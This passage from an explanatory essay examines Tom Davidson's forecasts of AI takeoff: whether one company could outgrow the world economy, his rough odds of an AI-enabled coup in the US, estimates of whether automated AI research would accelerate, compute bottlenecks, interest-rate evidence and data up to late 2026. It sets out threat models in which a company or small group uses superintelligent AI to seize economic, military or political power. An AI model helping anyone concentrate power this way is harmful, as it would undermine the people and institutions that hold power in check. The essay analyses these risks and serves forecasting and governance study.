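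To get past half, the company would also need physical assets. Davidson suggested that it could keep sole control of its AI and charge customers about 90% of the value the AI added. It could spend the profits on machinery, raw materials and land, and design its own robots. He imagined it making deals with governments for lightly regulated special economic zones in places such as Texas, Canada and Siberia.

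In the appendix to the Forethought essay, he worked out how fast this would have to happen. The world's machinery, buildings and other productive assets are worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its assets would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson himself estimated that robots and factories would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that he should have started counting after a software intelligence explosion, when the AI would be much more capable than when it first reached AGI and could design faster-growing factories. He then thought the company's chances were better than he had first said, but he would still bet against it. In the most plausible case he could come up with, the company had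 a six-month lead and $250 billion of assets. To reach $400 trillion in six months, those assets would have to double about every 17 days on average.

Existing companies could also hold out for a large share of the profits. ASML, for instance, could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead.

Davidson told Docker that the company would have some bargaining power with governments, because it could point to the prosperity it was creating or threaten to move abroad. But he admitted it was "a bit of a stretch" to imagine that nobody powerful would push back. A company could withhold its technology more easily than a country could, because a country would have to stop many competing firms from selling it.

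### Why economic dominance worries him

Davidson thought a company would more realistically get part of the way to outgrowing the world and use its wealth to gain political power, which would still be dangerous. Money helps with lobbying, and a government has less leverage over a company that runs much of the country's industry. Industrial strength can also become military strength.

A seizure of power could also make a country more likely to try to outgrow others. In the essay, Davidson wrote that a small group that had already seized power might be especially willing to block trade for this purpose, and better able to make a whole economy go along with it.

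Docker asked Davidson how likely it was that someone would use AI to carry out a coup in the next 30 years. He guessed "10% or something" for the US, compared with perhaps 2% if AI played no part. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, and he saw no interest in the US in regulating AI companies and too few effective limits on the president. These are rough judgements he made on the spot, without a model.

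Davidson didn't give a number, but he thought there was some risk of someone using AI to take power in the next five years. His reasoning depended on AI taking over AI research, because AI was much better at coding and research than at controlling robots. He said he couldn't rule out that this would happen within three years and that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later. Someone might then use it to take power in the fifth year. He said that without the possibility of an intelligence explosion, he would have seen no risk on that timescale.

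## What could slow it down, and what the evidence shows

Davidson's five-year scenario requires AI progress to keep speeding up after AI takes over the research. That would happen only if AI got better at research faster than good ideas became harder to find. For example, AI developers can remove the duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to find another way to improve their models.

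### Would automated research keep accelerating?

In their 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Daniel Eth compared the two effects using a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. This means that

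time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace of progress stays steady. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about a third as long as the first. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes nearly five times as long as the first.

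Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson's estimates ranged from 1 to 4. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, set them beside later and earlier ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, listed figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues, from Davidson and Tom Houlden, and from Ho and Whitfill, and added a new one:

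| Estimate | Evidence | *r* (range) | Change in time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | 1 to 4 | none to 41% less |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 15% more |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 11% less |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 13% less |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 28% less |
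| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 4% less |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The evidence leans towards acceleration but is far from conclusive.

The last column also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers always doubles useful effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes a similar assumption in the standard growth models, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Research can be split into only so many useful pieces at once. The author still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, though perhaps later.

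Tadepalli objects that treating research effort as a single quantity ignores quality, because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and so separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

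Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and in Tadepalli's model a software intelligence explosion happens only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If only capability does, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without running any more AI researchers.

Capability seems to be improving fast enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets 3.45 for capability, although the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

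Efficiency is much closer to the line. Using natural logarithms of yearly growth, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 and growth in research staff at 0.86:

*r* = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

If efficiency had grown slightly more slowly, *r* would be below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli points out that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so measuring it better would narrow the disagreement more than anything else would.

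Davidson's own organisation is about as uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would sustain the acceleration at about 50%. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guessed that the chance of getting more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year was about 60%, and the chance of getting more than ten years' worth in that time was about 20%. A burst of a few years' progress could happen even if *r* isn't above 1. When AI first takes over the research, there may suddenly be far more of it, even if each doubling after that takes longer.

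### Running out of chips for experiments

AI researchers also have to run experiments, often by training a model to see whether an idea works. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run theirs. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit. Davidson considers it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is his detailed response.

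Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put the objection in economic terms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research needs both mental work and computing power, and what matters is how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often describe this with an equation like the following, in which *L* is labour, *C* is computing power and both start at 1:

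research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit. With equal weights, as here, that limit is 2 times the original speed at ρ = −1, 4 times at ρ = −0.5 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2. There is no limit if ρ is zero or above.

Models of AI-driven growth usually use a substitution parameter of about −1 to −0.5, based on how easily machines and workers replace each other across whole economies. If the same range applied to AI research, a huge AI workforce would make that research only a few times faster.

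Davidson replies that labour can probably replace computing power in AI research more easily than economists have found it can replace other inputs in other fields. This is plausible because researchers short of chips have more ways to compensate than a factory short of machines. They can test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments early or choose their experiments more carefully.

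Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from data how well labour can substitute for computing power, and the answer depended on how they defined computing power. When they used the total amount available for research, labour was a good substitute. When they used the scale of experiments on the most advanced models, labour was hardly a substitute. So a shortage of chips may not slow researchers much if ideas that work in small experiments also work in the largest models.

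*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the equation also describes a single moment, while in an intelligence explosion each improvement affects the next. Better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, for instance, so the same chips can run more experiments a year later. That could loosen the limit over time, but only if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It wouldn't help much if the important experiments had to use ever larger models.

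### Would the wider economy follow?

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, don't dispute that AI could make the economy grow explosively. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they reviewed the arguments and, like Davidson in 2021, found a fairly strong case for explosive growth in the standard growth models. They thought it was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident in it yet. Their doubts included regulation, physical bottlenecks and how quickly automation could happen.

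Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu differ from Davidson mainly on how AI would transform the economy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, they argued that the change would be slower and broader, with AI spreading through many kinds of work over decades. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, finance and law changed too, and the growth depended on all of them. On this view, AI research can't advance much faster than the rest of the economy, because the economy supplies its chips, energy and data.

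Davidson's answer is that AI research may not need the rest of the economy to change first. He wrote his newest paper on growth, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), with Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. It covers change in both AI research and the wider economy, and describes two feedback loops. In one, progress in each field of research helps the others. In the other, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if software progress alone is not.

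In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model still reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite. The researchers also found that bottlenecks didn't change the result if automation spread quickly enough.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks most jobs must be automated before growth can take off, but a weaker one to Erdil and Besiroglu. The simulation starts with AI already doing all software research, and they doubt that AI will do that soon without a much broader change in the economy.

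Epoch AI had a different criticism, aimed at the 2023 takeoff model, which it had helped to code. Davidson had fixed the important economic decisions in advance, including when investors "wake up" and how fast they then increase their spending, whether or not that is the best use of their money.

Epoch AI built a model called GATE in 2025 to correct this. It keeps the idea that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. But the people in GATE look ahead and choose how much to consume and how much to invest, including in chips and AI development, to be as well off as possible over time. If they expect AI to pay off, they start investing before it does. This could make AGI arrive sooner, but it could also mean that less of the increase in spending happens during takeoff.

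GATE's approach makes more sense if investors can see what is coming. Real investors may not, in which case Davidson's sudden wake-up could be more realistic, even though he had to choose its timing himself.

### Do markets expect a fast takeoff?

If investors do see explosive growth coming, it should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Companies would also want to borrow so that they could build chips and factories. More borrowing and less saving would push rates up. A standard equation in economics puts the effect on savers like this:

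real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ is how quickly the value they place on an extra dollar falls as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30%, Davidson's definition of explosive growth, gives 31%. The exact numbers depend on θ, but if investors were confident that such growth was coming soon, real interest rates would be much higher than they are today.

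Halperin had used this test in January 2023, three years before the paper with Davidson, when he, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know). They found that real rates had tended to be higher in countries and periods with faster expected growth. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets weren't expecting AI to transform the economy within 30 years. They argued that fear of AI destroying humanity should also raise rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

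Rates have risen since then, but not by much. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 1.5% a year when the three economists were writing, and roughly 2.5% for much of 2025. Even if the whole increase came from higher expected growth, it would amount to about one extra percentage point of growth a year with θ at 1.

The rise in interest rates may have other causes. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that US spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year. The economy was already at full employment with inflation above target, so extra demand on that scale pushes interest rates up. AI can therefore raise rates because companies are spending a lot on it now, even if no one expects 30% growth.

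Investors look more optimistic, but share prices are a poor test of Davidson's forecast. By Furman's figures, seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors clearly expect AI to make these companies a lot of money, but a company's profits can triple in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

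Interest rates are a better test, but an imperfect one. If most people expect AI to take their jobs and a few owners to get the gains, they may save more, which would push rates down. Markets can also be wrong, so while low rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect a fast takeoff, they are weaker evidence that one won't happen, especially if few of those investors have studied AI closely.

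### The record up to late 2026

AI has improved most visibly in the work Davidson expected it to take over early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Among these tasks, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (TechRadar, 2026).

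Davidson's 2023 formula uses the share of *all* research work that AI can do. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that people gave to the agents. It leaves out projects that take weeks and the work of deciding what to investigate. Putting 46% into the formula would give research going between 1.9 and 6.4 times as fast, but these omissions make that estimate unreliable.

The effects on the whole economy are much smaller. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the construction of data centres had raised output by about 0.3%. The effect was small because American companies import most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI and exclude any productivity gains from using it. Furman called the signs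 of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found much the same for jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they concluded that AI's effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed. AI use was growing rapidly, but most firms were using it lightly or not at all. Productivity had picked up recently, but probably for reasons that predated generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the models that came out that autumn.

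None of this shows whether AI has reached the 20% of cognitive tasks at which Davidson's takeoff begins. OpenAI measured one kind of work at one company and didn't weight the tasks by their value in the 2020 economy. Furman measured spending, and Carollo and colleagues studied the effects of the AI that firms actually use. Davidson's threshold depends on what AI could do if firms spent up to a year adapting to it.

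By Davidson's rough figures, AI that did a fifth of the world's cognitive work could add about 10% to world output. The US data rule out anything close to that having happened already. It is still possible that AI could do that much work and firms haven't yet adopted it, but this gets harder to believe as time passes, because competition should push at least some firms to use AI if they could do so profitably within a year.

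Davidson's estimate of less than 1% is from 2023, before any of these models existed. The closest thing to a newer measurement covers only AI research. According to Tadepalli, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task in 2026. They weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the overall shares, not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't redo the calculation with different weights. To test Davidson's threshold, someone would have to do the same for every occupation, but weight the tasks by their value in 2020. They would also have to judge what AI could do after a year of adaptation, as well as what it does now.
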